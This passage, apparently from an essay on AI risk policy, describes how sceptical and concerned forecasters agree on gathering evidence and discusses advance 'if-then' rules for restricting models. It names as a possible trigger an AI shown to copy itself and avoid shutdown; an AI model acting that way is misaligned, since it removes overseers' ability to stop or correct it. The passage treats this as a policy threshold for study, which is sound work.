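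Several of these are also on Casper's list. The two sides now largely agree on how to get better evidence, although neither has persuaded the other about the size of the risk. Some of the forecasters also saw common ground on policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

They have not agreed on what evidence would justify restricting a model. Bommasani's group suggests "if this happens, then we do that" rules, which people can accept in advance even if they disagree about whether the "if" will happen. The cruxes from 2023 are natural candidates for the "if". For example, a rule could apply if AI is shown to copy itself and avoid shutdown, a finding that mattered to both groups. Whoever writes the rule would still have to decide how convincing the demonstration must be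 and whether a company could keep the results secret.
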